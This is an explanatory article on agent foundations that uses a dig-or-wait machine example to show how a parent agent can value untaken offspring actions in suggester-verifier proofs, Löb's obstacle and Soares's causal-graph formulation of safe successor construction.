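# How an agent can evaluate actions its offspring does not take

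## Why an agent asks what its offspring would have done otherwise

In decision theory and the theory of artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that makes observations and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Some actions create other agents. For example, a programmer may write a program that makes decisions, and a program may write another program or rewrite its own code. The agent that does the creating is called the parent, and the agent it creates is its offspring, even if that is a rewritten version of the parent. Before creating its offspring, the parent needs some reason to expect that the offspring will serve the parent's goals at least as well as the alternatives would.

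A parent can get that reason by checking what a simple offspring would do in each situation. The designer of a thermostat, for example, can go through the temperatures one by one and see whether the heating comes on when it should. Checking fails when the offspring is meant to be smarter than its parent. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, observe that a parent able to check what its offspring would do in every scenario would already know the offspring's actions, so the offspring would be no smarter than the parent. In their example, ordinary program verification might establish that a drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but an artificial general running an entire war is a different problem, because it has far more room to come up with strategies that nobody expected. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research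 Institute (MIRI), which produced much of the literature on this subject.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named the observation the Vingean principle in 2013, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is for people to predict minds smarter than their own. The principle requires a theory of agents to let a parent trust offspring whose particular actions the parent cannot predict. People often extend this kind of trust. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) mentions a traveler who plans a driving route through a new city but not each step, and trusts a later self with the rest. The article *Vingean reflection* describes a closer case. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue did not know which moves it would make against Garry Kasparov, but from the way it searched through game trees they could reasonably believe that it would try to win, and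 try effectively. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, states the technical requirement that the successor's observations, thoughts and actions should appear only inside quantifiers. This means the parent may reason about "every action the offspring might take" but may not rely on knowing which action it will take.

A parent usually can't show that every action its offspring might take will be the best available, because it would have to rule out better options that it has never thought of. It can instead make a more modest claim that compares the offspring with a known default. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) give their agents a fallback policy, which an agent follows unless it has a proof that some other action is at least as good. The fallback can be as simple as doing nothing,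 which they note is at least unlikely to destroy the world.

If the offspring finds an action better than its default, it takes that action instead. The parent has a guarantee that whatever the offspring does is worth at least as much as the default would have been in the same situation. To use that guarantee, the parent must put a value on the default, which the offspring may never take.

### A small example

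A parent is deciding whether to build a machine for a remote site. The machine will observe the weather, which is clear with probability 0.6 and stormy with probability 0.4, and then either wait or dig. Success is worth 1 and failure 0, so each value can be read as the chance that the job succeeds.

| | Clear (probability 0.6) | Storm (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dig | 0.9 | 0.2 |

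A policy is a function from observations to actions; "dig if clear, wait if there is a storm" is a policy. The symbol π′ stands for the offspring's policy, o′ for its observation and a′ for its action, so that a′ = π′(o′). Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Always digging, for instance, has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. In general, if EU′(o′, a′) is the value of taking action a′ after observing o′, a policy is worth

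Σ P(o′) · EU′(o′, π′(o′)),

with the sum running over the observations. Two observations and two actions allow four policies:

| Policy | Expected utility | At least as good as waiting, in each weather? |
|---|---|---|
| Dig if clear, wait in a storm | 0.54 + 0.20 = 0.74 | Yes |
| Always dig | 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62 | No: digging in a storm is worse |
| Always wait | 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50 | Yes |
| Wait if clear, dig in a storm | 0.30 + 0.08 = 0.38 | No: digging in a storm is worse |

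The offspring's fallback policy is to wait. The parent also has a fallback policy, worth 0.45, which it will follow if it builds nothing.

A parent that could work out the best policy would see that it is worth 0.74 and build the machine. Suppose the parent cannot work it out, but knows from the machine's design that in each weather the machine will do something at least as good as waiting. Waiting is worth 0.5 in clear weather and 0.5 in a storm, so the machine is worth at least 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5. Since 0.5 is more than 0.45, the parent should build. The parent does not need to know which action the machine will take or what digging is worth. It does not need the odds of a storm either, because waiting is worth the same in both weathers.

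This argument gives only a loose estimate. The parent can establish a gain of 0.05, while the best machine would bring 0.29. Some good machines also fail the test. A machine that always digs would beat the parent's fallback by a wide margin, but it does worse than waiting in a storm, so the parent cannot use this argument to approve it. Doing at least as well as the default at every observation is sufficient for the parent's purposes, but not necessary.

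In a case this small, the parent wouldn't really be ignorant. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* makes the same reservation about very simple, closed domains, where the best play may already be known, which would make superhuman play impossible. But the number of policies grows fast. Ten possible actions and a hundred possible observations give 10^100 policies, and as Demski and Garrabrant point out in a related context, searching through reactions to observations is a much larger task than searching through actions. The parent can avoid that search by reasoning from the default.

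### What the value of an untaken action means

If the parent builds the best machine, the machine digs whenever the weather is clear. The table's entry for waiting in clear weather then describes something that never happens, but the parent's argument depends on it. The table stipulates 0.5 for this entry, while a real parent has to get the number from its model of the world. Researchers have proposed several ways to do so. The parent can intervene on the action in a causal graph, suppose that the offspring's program gives a different output, condition on a statement about the offspring's policy, or learn the value from experience.

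A parent cannot always use ordinary conditional probability to evaluate an action its offspring does not take. The probability of success given waiting in clear weather is the probability of success, waiting and clear weather together, divided by the probability of waiting in clear weather. If the parent knows the machine never waits in clear weather, both numbers are zero, and Demski and Garrabrant note that the calculation gives 0/0. A parent that cannot predict its offspring may give waiting some small probability. The division is then possible, but the result may still not measure how well this machine would do if it waited. If the machines that wait in clear weather are mostly the ones with a broken drill, the ratio mostly measures how well machines with broken drills do.

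The missing information is easier to see in a Bayes net, a directed graph of variables in which each variable has a table of its probabilities for every setting of the variables with arrows into it. In the example, arrows run from Weather to Action, and from both Weather and Action to Result. The table for Action holds the machine's policy, and the table for Result has a row for waiting in clear weather, with a success probability of 0.5. If the machine never waits in clear weather, changing that 0.5 to 0.1 leaves the probability of every event the same, so no one could distinguish the two nets by observing the machine's behavior. But the change does affect the parent agent's decision. With 0.1 in that row, the default is worth only 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.26, which is below 0.45, so the argument for building fails.

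A causal graph is a Bayes net whose arrows stand for causes, so it also determines what happens when a variable is set from outside. Even a full set of tables does not determine this without the causal reading. A net with an arrow from a barometer to the weather can fit the same frequencies as a net with the arrow reversed, but turning the needle by hand does not cause a storm, so the causal graph has the arrow from the weather to the barometer. Setting a variable from outside is called an intervention and written do(X := x). It cuts the arrows into X, gives X the value x and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. In the agent's case, do(Action := wait) cuts the arrow from Weather to Action. The weather is still clear with probability 0.6, the table for Result still applies, and in clear weather the answer is 0.5. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) uses this notation for successor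 agents, with each agent as a node that computes a function of its observation.

A structural causal model replaces the tables with explicit equations and noise terms, so it can also answer questions about a particular case after the fact. Suppose the machine dug in clear weather and failed, and we want to know whether waiting would have worked. In one model, there is a single random number between 0 and 1, and an action succeeds if the number is below the action's entry in the table. Digging failed, so the number was at least 0.9, and waiting, which needs a number below 0.5, would have failed too. In another model, each action has its own independent random number, so the failed dig doesn't change the probability that waiting would have succeeded, which is still 0.5. Before the machine acts, both models give waiting in clear weather the same 0.5 probability of success. In the terms of *Foundations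 of Structural Causal Models*, they are interventionally equivalent but not counterfactually equivalent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* says that causal models can both predict the effects of interventions and settle counterfactual claims. These two uses are easy to confuse. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes them by asking "What if I make it happen?" for the first and "What if I had acted differently?" for the second. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) describes a ladder with three levels, seeing, doing and imagining, and these questions belong to the second and third. A parent deciding whether to build an offspring is asking about doing. It compares averages in advance and has no outcome yet to look back on, so the right causal graph is enough. The literature on successor agents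 often uses the word "counterfactual" anyway. For example, Fallenstein and Soares "counterfactually assume" that the offspring takes its fallback action, whether or not it really does.

### The offspring as an ordinary part of the world

Interventions are straightforward when the agent is outside the thing it acts on. Demski and Garrabrant call such an agent dualistic and give the example of someone playing a video game. The player affects the game only through the controller, and the game is a function from button presses to pictures, so finding out what another press would have done means giving the function another input. An embedded agent is part of the environment it is trying to influence, so it has no such function, and which action it takes is itself a fact about that environment.

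Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring worked out a formal version of this in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012). They write that the traditional framework computes the agent separately from its environment, and that an agent may behave very riskily if it does not recognize that outside forces might alter its memory or hardware. They remove the separation in two steps. First they move the agent's code and memory into the environment, which can then change them, though an external device still runs the code. Then they drop the device and let the environment do the computing. In one of their examples, the agent is a pattern of cells in a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change by fixed local rules. The agent scores 1 as long as a critical part of it, its "heart", survives, and other patterns drifting in from outside may destroy it.

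The value of an agent in this framework is

V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)],

with the sum running over the possible values of πₜ. Here πₜ is the whole state of the agent at step t, ρ is the probability that the environment turns the earlier states into that one, u is the utility and γₜ is a discount factor. The designer picks the initial program π₁, up to some maximum length, so as to make V as large as possible. On Orseau and Ring's account, only the process that defines this first program, such as a team of programmers, exercises genuine choice. Everything the agent does afterward is a result of the environment's computation.

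Fallenstein and Soares apply the same view to a machine deciding what its next version should be. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal dualistic agent, assumes that its future versions will choose the actions with the highest expected utility. An embedded agent has to establish that its future versions will behave well, using the same tools it uses to reason about the rest of the world. This lets it evaluate a radical redesign in the same way as leaving its code unchanged. Demski and Garrabrant likewise see no deep difference between building a successor that shares one's goals and keeping one's own goals stable over time. More recent work on "tiling", such as *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), studies the conditions under which agents keep their properties over time.

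The embedded view makes untaken actions harder to value, though. Orseau and Ring's formula compares different first programs, but then averages only over what the environment might produce. It has no term for a later version doing something other than what its program makes it do. Soares and Fallenstein consider the extreme case of a deterministic agent in a deterministic world, which will take exactly one action. Evaluating any other action requires a world in which an algorithm returns something it does not return, and they found no satisfactory theory of how to construct such a world.

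In their paper on self-reference, Fallenstein and Soares deal with this by assuming a function EU(o, a) that assigns an expected utility to every pair of an observation and an action, even if the agent would never take that action. The function contains essentially all of the agent's model of the environment. The agent needs only a definition of the function in the language of set theory, and may never compute any of its values. The setup doesn't guarantee that the definition is right about untaken actions, and if it is wrong about them, the offspring's behavior may never reveal the mistake.

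## How the question enters a proof that an offspring is safe to build

Fallenstein and Soares use the function EU(o, a) in a proof that one agent can safely build another. Their agent has a fallback policy, written πfb, and a component that tries to improve on it, the suggester. After an observation o, the suggester proposes an action a together with a formal proof of the inequality

EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, πfb(o)).

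Fallenstein and Soares call this inequality the target theorem. A second component, the verifier, checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes action a. If the proof contains a mistake, or the suggester returns an error instead of a proposal, the agent takes its fallback action πfb(o). An agent with this design is a suggester-verifier agent.

The proof must follow from the axioms of a fixed formal theory T, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Checking the proof is mechanical, so a designer can use a clever suggester without understanding or trusting it. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel hoped for an AI that would be "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". Fallenstein and Soares apply the first half of this phrase to their agent's suggester, which should find something beneficial, and the second half to the fallback and the verifier, which should keep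 the agent from doing worse than its default.

Being better than the default is a low bar for an action to meet. In their 2013 paper on tiling agents, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff imagined an agent that is meant to save humanity from an asteroid and does nothing by default. If the first alternative it considers is to save a thousand people and then shut down, it accepts and loses the chance to save billions.

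The verifier also rejects good actions whenever the suggester fails to find a proof. Automatic checks on self-modification can't avoid this kind of loss in general. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved that no checking program that always finishes can approve every improvement and nothing else. For any such checker, they construct a program that runs the checker on its own code, then outputs 0 (failure) if the checker approves it and 1 (success) if the checker rejects it, so the checker is wrong either way. A suggester-verifier agent gives up some improvements to rule out changes for the worse. Amin similarly proposes, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, that when software can inspect and modify itself, each modification should carry a proof.

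### From three premises to the target theorem

Suppose the action a is to build an offspring. Fallenstein and Soares give each agent one observation and one action. They define the action to include the agent's resulting internal state, so a self-rewrite is also an action.

The offspring will make observation o′ with probability P′(o′) and then follow its policy π′. There is also a probability P′(∗) that the boundary between the offspring and the world breaks down, so that the offspring no longer observes something and then acts. At the remote site, for example, a falling rock might crush the machine before it sees the weather. The expected utility is EU′∗ if the boundary breaks down and EU′(o′, a′) otherwise, as before.

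The parent needs proofs in T of three premises:

(1) EU(o, a) = P′(∗) · EU′∗ + Σ P′(o′) · EU′(o′, π′(o′))

(2) P′(∗) · EU′∗ + Σ P′(o′) · EU′(o′, π′fb(o′)) ≥ EU(o, πfb(o))

(3) EU′(o′, π′(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, π′fb(o′)) for every observation o′

Here π′fb is the offspring's fallback policy, and the sums run over the observations. Premise (1) gives the value of building the offspring as an average over what it will really do. Premise (2) replaces the offspring's real actions with its fallback actions and compares the result with the parent's fallback. In this premise, the parent supposes that the offspring follows its fallback, even at observations where it will do something else. Premise (3) is that the offspring's real action is at least as good as its fallback action at each observation.

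To prove the target theorem, we multiply each inequality in (3) by P′(o′), add them up, and add P′(∗) · EU′∗ to both sides. The left side is then EU(o, a) by premise (1), and the right side is at least EU(o, πfb(o)) by premise (2). So EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, πfb(o)), and the parent may build the offspring.

For the best machine in the example, if the boundary never breaks down, the premises give

0.74 ≥ 0.50 ≥ 0.45.

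These are the values of the machine's own policy, of always waiting and of the parent's fallback. Now suppose that a rock destroys the machine with probability 0.1 and the job then fails. The value of the machine's own policy falls to 0.666 and that of always waiting falls to 0.45, which is just enough to satisfy premise (2). With any higher risk, the premise fails, although the best machine would still be well worth building.

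### How wrong the value of an untaken action can be

The second number depends on the value of waiting in clear weather, which the offspring never does. Let x be the value that EU′ assigns to it. Premise (1) relates EU′ to the world only at the actions the offspring takes, which are digging in clear weather and waiting in a storm, so x does not appear in it. Premise (2) becomes 0.6x + 0.4 × 0.5 ≥ 0.45, which holds if x is at least about 0.417. Premise (3) requires 0.9 ≥ x in clear weather, and in a storm its two sides are equal. The proof therefore works for any x from about 0.417 to 0.9, so x does not have to equal the true value, 0.5.

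| Value x of waiting in clear weather | Value if the machine always waited | Does the proof go through? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.38 | No: premise (2) fails |
| 0.50 (the true value) | 0.50 | Yes |
| 0.80 | 0.68 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | No: premise (3) fails |

The parent's conclusion is true throughout that range, however wrong x is, because building this machine is worth 0.74, the parent's fallback is worth 0.45, and x affects only a number in between.

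But the offspring also uses EU′, because its verifier accepts an action only if it comes with a proof about EU′. Suppose EU′ wrongly assigns 0.4 to digging in clear weather and is right about everything else. The offspring cannot prove that digging is at least as good as waiting, so it always waits. All three premises hold, since 0.50 ≥ 0.50 ≥ 0.45, and the parent is right to prefer this offspring to its own fallback. But the offspring gets 0.24 less expected utility than the best policy would, and because it never digs, it never gets a result that could correct the 0.4.

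An offspring can even do worse than its own fallback. Suppose EU′ is right about digging but assigns 0.7 to waiting in clear weather and 0.1 to waiting in a storm. With these values, a machine that always digs satisfies the premises, since 0.62 ≥ 0.46 ≥ 0.45. In a storm, its verifier accepts a proof that 0.2 ≥ 0.1, so the machine digs with a 0.2 chance of success, although waiting would have given it a 0.5 chance. The target theorem is still true, because building the machine really is worth 0.62.

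If the offspring overvalues an action and therefore takes it, the parent's conclusion is no longer reliable. With x = 0.95, a machine that relies on EU′ waits in clear weather, so x now appears in premise (1). The premise puts the value of building at 0.77, but a machine that always waits is worth only 0.5. A parent whose own fallback was worth 0.6 would build the machine and be worse off.

Only someone who knows that the machine digs in clear weather can tell that x is harmless there. A parent that can't predict its offspring doesn't know which values of EU′ will go unused. To prove premise (1), it needs a definition of EU′ that is right whichever action the offspring takes, so the definition must also cover waiting in clear weather. The premises constrain how the values fit together but don't provide a method for finding them.

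Untaken actions come into the proof because the parent compares the offspring with a fallback. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's basic condition, from a year earlier, involves no such comparison. It requires the parent to establish, for every action open to the offspring, that if the offspring takes the action, then it has proved that the action will either achieve the goal or change nothing. In ordinary logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false, so an untaken action meets the condition automatically, without being assigned a value. But the condition does not rank actions, so the parent can't use it to show that an offspring with a 0.74 chance of success is better than a fallback with a 0.45 chance.

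### Whether the parent can trust the offspring's proofs

Premise (3) would be hard to prove even if every value of EU′ were correct, because the parent can't check the offspring's action at each observation. What it can do is read the offspring's program. If the offspring is also a suggester-verifier agent, the program shows that there are only two possibilities at each observation. Either the offspring takes its fallback action, and the two sides of (3) are equal, or its verifier has accepted a proof, in some theory T′, that its action is at least as good as the fallback. In the second case, the parent still has to get from "the offspring has a proof" to "the inequality is true". For that it needs a further premise, again with a proof in T:

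(4) For every n, if T′ proves φ(n), then φ(n).

Here φ(n) can be any statement about a number n, and numbers can stand for observations and actions. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true, so premise (4) expresses the parent's trust that the offspring's theory is sound.

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules out using the same theory for parent and offspring. According to Löb's theorem, if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T also proves φ. To see why, let L be the sentence "if T proves L, then φ". If T proves L, it can also prove that this proof exists, and the two together yield φ. T is strong enough to formalize this argument, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves φ". Combined with "if T proves φ, then φ", this gives "if T proves L, then φ", which is L. So T proves L and therefore, by the first step, φ.

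A theory that satisfies (4) for itself therefore proves every such statement, including 0 = 1. Fallenstein and Soares point out that it would prove that every action is at least as good as the offspring's fallback, which would make the fallback the worst possible policy. In the example, T would prove that digging in a storm is at least as good as waiting, that is, 0.2 ≥ 0.5. If both agents use ZFC, which mathematicians generally assume to be consistent, the parent can't prove (4), and the argument fails even for obviously safe rewrites. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described this problem, called the Löbian obstacle, in their 2013 paper.

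The obstacle also affects an older design, the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber set out in *Goedel Machines*. His essay on the history and future of AI, *2006* (2007), describes a machine that starts with a utility function and axioms about its hardware, software and environment. It searches for proofs that a rewrite of its code will increase utility, and makes the rewrite when it finds one. In Fallenstein and Soares's terms, a Gödel machine is a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback is to turn itself into another suggester-verifier agent with the same kind of fallback. Leaving its code unchanged is a special case of this fallback.

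A Gödel machine has trouble approving another Gödel machine that uses the same theory, and it also has trouble valuing its own default, which is to carry on without a rewrite. To justify a rewrite, it must show that rewriting is better than carrying on, but the value of carrying on depends on which proofs its later self will accept. If its theory were inconsistent, the later self could accept a proof of anything, and might by luck choose the best possible action. Since the machine can't rule this out, it can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than carrying on. A fixed default such as waiting avoids this problem because its value doesn't depend on later proofs.

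Letting an agent trust its own future proofs can lead to the procrastination paradox, which Fallenstein and Soares illustrate with an agent that wants a button pressed and does not care when. At each step, the agent can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it faces the same choice at the next step, with the same code. It reasons that its later self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed. In both cases the button gets pressed, so the agent sees no need to press it now. Every later self reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed.

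Here the agent values the untaken action correctly. Its fallback is to press the button, and premise (2) holds because the goal would be achieved if its later self did so. The agent fails because it trusts its later self's proofs, and each version relies on a fallback that no version takes. An agent that uses ZFC can't complete this reasoning, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle prevents the failure in this case, and that a good remedy for the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

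### Partial remedies

One remedy is for each offspring to use a weaker theory than its parent. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ with added axioms stating that Tₙ is sound. A parent that uses T₇ can trust an offspring that uses T₆, but after seven generations the offspring uses T₀ and can't justify another rewrite this way.

Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of sound theories that avoids this limit. Each theory Tₙ proves that the next one, Tₙ₊₁, is sound for statements of the form "for every ℓ, ψ(k, ℓ)", where a computer can check ψ for any particular k and ℓ. If the environment is computable, "up to time ℓ, the AI does not destroy the world" is a suitable ψ. To make the target theorem fit this form, Fallenstein and Soares replace expected utility with a discounted sum over time steps. The utility at each step is between 0 and 1, so the steps after a cutoff can't add more than the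 sum of the remaining discount factors. A computer can then check the comparison between two infinite sums as a collection of comparisons between finite sums, one for each pair of cutoffs.

One participant in the discussion of *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* suggests that discounting may also help with the paradox, but is unsure about accepting it. An agent that discounts the future in this way has to accept that a wonderful civilization could die out after some finite time and still be almost as good as one that lasted forever, and the participant asks whether this is true.

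The workshop notes in *Vingean reflection* report that Fallenstein's sequence, there called the "consistency waterfall", avoids both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. But they describe it as unsatisfactory, because an agent in the sequence has to modify itself at every step so that its earlier self can still trust it. Under most of the designs, an agent also can't rely on its own records of what it has proved. If it proves a difficult theorem, writes it in a notebook and reads the entry a week later, it can conclude that it once had a proof, but because of the Löbian obstacle it can't conclude that the theorem is true.

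Other researchers have changed the logic. Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) adds a notion of assertibility to arithmetic, which lets a system verify its own soundness in a certain sense. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they allow self-referential sentences, and proposes two replacements. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces full certification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

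Demski and colleagues, who sketch tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility, credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that agents can also avoid the obstacle by reasoning probabilistically. Probabilistic reasoning does not remove every problem of self-trust, however. Fallenstein and Soares note that a probabilistic system by Paul Christiano and colleagues runs into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as systems based on proofs.

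None of these remedies would let the parent learn what waiting in clear weather is worth. A sound theory proves only true statements about the function EU′, but EU′ may describe the world wrongly. If its definition assigns 0.8 to waiting in clear weather, an offspring with a sound theory can prove that the value is 0.8, even if waiting is really worth something else. In a related result, Moser and colleagues prove that when a checker uses a computable score in place of the true one, a series of updates can raise the computable score and lower the true score at every step. Fallenstein and Soares's original proof required only that the agent have a definition of EU in set theory. Their use of the infinite sequence requires more, because the utilities must be computable rational numbers, for untaken actions as well as taken ones.

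The literature on self-trust mostly treats the values of actions the offspring does not take as a separate matter. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a further paper by Fallenstein and Soares on how an agent can reason reliably about its future versions, and the workshop notes list decision theory as an open area of its own. Soares's version of the proof obtains these values by intervening on the offspring's action in a causal graph.

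## Setting the offspring's action by intervention in a causal graph

Soares treats the offspring's action like any other variable in the parent's model of the world. If the model is a causal graph, the parent can work out what would follow from setting any variable to any value. It can set the offspring's action to "wait" just as it could set the weather to "clear", even if the offspring would never wait. Pearl (2014), in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning*, calls a Bayes net "an efficient code for predicting the effects of atomic interventions", where an atomic intervention sets one variable to one value. The net doesn't need a separate entry for each intervention, because the parent can predict the effects by replacing the mechanism that determines that variable and keeping the rest.

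The parent needs the same operation to choose its own action. It can build the machine or follow its fallback, but not both, so it has to value at least one action that it will not take. In Soares's version, the target theorem is

E[U | O = o, do(A := a)] ≥ E[U | O = o, do(A := πfb(o))],

where U is utility, O is the parent's observation and A is its action. A parent that uses this comparison already accepts that an action has a definite value when something sets it from outside. It would need a reason to treat its offspring's action differently from its own.

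Interventions also stop the parent from treating an action as evidence about its causes. In one of Pearl's examples, someone who sees that a sprinkler is on can infer that the season is dry and that it probably hasn't rained. If they turn the sprinkler on themselves, they can infer neither, and they change only its effects, which are whether the pavement is wet and slippery.

The same difference matters at the remote site. Suppose one machine in five has a broken drill, and in clear weather those machines wait while the others dig. Waiting in clear weather succeeds with probability 0.1 if the drill is broken and 0.6 if it works. A parent that conditions on the machine waiting infers that the drill is broken, values waiting at 0.1, and would therefore reject a good machine. If the parent instead sets the action to "wait", it still believes the drill has a one in five chance of being broken,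 and it values waiting at 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.5.

### Agents as nodes

Soares wrote the report in May 2014, and MIRI released it as a technical report. It translates the proof by Fallenstein and Soares into causal graphs, partly to simplify the conditions. In the original proof, EU and EU′ are two separate functions, and the parent needs a premise that connects them. In the translation, both come from one graph. If the parent is certain to succeed in installing the offspring's program, they are

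EU(o, a) = E[U | O = o, do(A := a)]

EU′(o′, a′) = E[U | O = o, do(A := a), O′ = o′, do(A′ := a′)].

An agent in such a graph is a node that computes a function of its observation node. The parent is node A, which observes O and follows the function π. Building an offspring is an action that fixes the function at another node. If the parent takes action a, node A′ computes π′ from its own observation node, O′.

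In the running example, O′ is the weather, A′ is the machine's action and U is 1 if the job succeeds. Arrows run from A and O′ to A′, and from O′ and A′ to U. The parent's own observation plays no part, so the graph can leave it out. For the best machine, the table at A′ is:

| Parent's action | Weather | Offspring's action |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Clear | Dig |
| Build | Storm | Wait |
| Follow the fallback | Either | None |

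The table at U has the four success probabilities from before, plus an entry of 0.45 for when there is no machine. The node A′ therefore exists even if the parent never builds anything. Building the machine changes which rows of the table at A′ apply.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines causal influence diagrams, a common way of drawing decision problems, as having tables only for the variables that are not decisions. A separately supplied policy completes the distribution, so the modeler can evaluate another policy by supplying that one instead. Soares, by contrast, can't leave A′ without a table, because what that node computes is a consequence of the parent's action. The parent has to override the table to find out what would happen if the offspring acted differently.

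In the text, Soares describes the parent as making A′ be a function, but in the equations A′ is the action that the function returns. The interventions in the proof have to be on the action, because replacing the function would mean asking about a machine with a different program. In the example, the two interventions give the same answer, since the program affects the result only through the action, but they can give different answers if something else in the world reads the program.

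### The proof when installation is certain

The parent has to prove four things in its theory T. Two are familiar: that the offspring's theory T′ is sound, and that at each observation the offspring either takes its fallback action or has a proof in T′ that its action is at least as good. Soares adds that the offspring need not have exactly the parent's design, as long as its program provably behaves this way.

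The parent must also show that the offspring's fallback policy is at least as good as its own:

Eₒₐ[U | do(A′ := π′fb(O′))] ≥ E[U | O = o, do(A := πfb(o))].

The subscript is Soares's shorthand for "given that the parent observed o and we set its action to a". The intervention on the left makes the machine's action A′ follow the fallback policy in whatever weather occurs, rather than fixing it at one value, so the arrow from the weather stays. Pearl allows conditional strategies of this kind and computes their effects by replacing the action's own table with the strategy.

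The fourth statement is the installation condition:

P(A′ = π′(O′) | O = o, do(A := a)) = 1.

It requires that the offspring's node is certain to act as π′ prescribes if the parent takes action a. Without this requirement, the parent could have an excellent program for its offspring but no way to get it running.

From these four statements, the parent can derive the target theorem in five steps:

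Eₒₐ[U]

= Eₒₐ[U | do(A′ := π′(O′))]

= Σ Pₒₐ(o′) · Eₒₐ[U | O′ = o′, do(A′ := π′(o′))]

≥ Σ Pₒₐ(o′) · Eₒₐ[U | O′ = o′, do(A′ := π′fb(o′))]

= Eₒₐ[U | do(A′ := π′fb(O′))]

≥ E[U | O = o, do(A := πfb(o))].

For the best machine, the six lines have the values

0.74 = 0.74 = 0.54 + 0.20 ≥ 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50 ≥ 0.45.

The top line is the value of building the machine and letting it act. The line below is the value of building it and then setting its action, by an outside intervention, to the one its policy prescribes. The installation condition makes the action the same in both cases, so both values are 0.74.

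This step assumes the offspring's action has its own node. A simpler graph, with one arrow from the parent's action to the result, could give the right values for building (0.74) and for the parent's fallback (0.45), but it would have no node for the machine's action, so the parent could not set that action. The step also assumes the rest of the graph behaves the same whatever causes the action. If digging worked better when the machine's own program started the drill than when someone else did, the two lines would differ.

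The parent now splits the value by observation. It weights the value in each kind of weather by that weather's probability, which gives 0.6 × 0.9 for clear weather and 0.4 × 0.5 for a storm. *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2012) uses the same kind of case analysis for a doctor who chooses treatments according to test results. Nobody knows in advance which treatment the patient will get, but the doctor's known policy determines a treatment for each set of test results.

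Here the proof assumes that the offspring's observation does not depend on its action. The weather in the example meets this condition, because the arrow runs from the weather to the action and this kind of causal graph has no loops. But in the doctor's case, a follow-up test may show the side effects of an earlier treatment, so Shpitser and Pearl have to weight the test results by their probabilities under the treatments that the policy would prescribe.

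An offspring that acts more than once raises the same difficulty. Suppose that the machine works for two days, and that on the second day digging is worth 0.9 in clear weather and 0.3 in a storm, while waiting is worth 0.8 and 0.2. Digging is better by 0.1 in either weather, but digging on the first day lowers the chance of a clear second day from 0.6 to 0.2. The second day then has an expected value of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42 for a machine that digs on both days, and 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56 for one that waits on both days. A policy that takes the better action at every observation can therefore do worse, because policies affect how likely each observation is. Soares's offspring makes one observation and takes one action, so this difficulty does not arise in the proof.

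**Comparing the action with the fallback.** For each kind of weather, the parent replaces the offspring's real action with its fallback action. As in the original proof, the offspring's design and the soundness of T′ ensure that the fallback action is worth no more than the real one. In a storm the two are the same action, worth 0.5, and in clear weather the real action is worth 0.9 and the fallback 0.5.

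The 0.5 for clear weather comes from a row of the table at U that the machine's behavior never uses. The proof assumes that values in rows for untaken actions can be right or wrong.

The parent adds the fallback values, 0.30 and 0.20, to get 0.50 as the value of a machine that always waits. This relies again on the earlier assumption about observations, because the weather must be clear with probability 0.6 for that machine as well as for the real one.

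By the condition on the fallback policies, always waiting (0.50) is worth at least as much as the parent's own fallback (0.45). The top and bottom lines together make up the target theorem, so the parent may build the machine.

### Filling in the rows for untaken actions

The machine's behavior can't supply the missing row, since it is the same whether the row contains 0.5 or 0.1. The difficulty is visible in a formula that Pearl gives for the distribution after an intervention. For any outcome in which the variable Xⱼ has the value x,

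P(x₁, …, xₙ | do(Xⱼ := x)) = Π P(xᵢ | paᵢ) = P(x₁, …, xₙ) / P(xⱼ | paⱼ),

where paᵢ stands for the values of the variables with arrows into Xᵢ, and the product runs over every variable except Xⱼ. The product needs the net's tables. The fraction on the right needs the joint distribution, which is the probability of every combination of events, and also the probability of the action given its causes.

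The two expressions agree when the action has positive probability. For waiting in clear weather, the fraction is 0/0, but the product is still defined. If we set the action to "wait", the probability of clear weather and success is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

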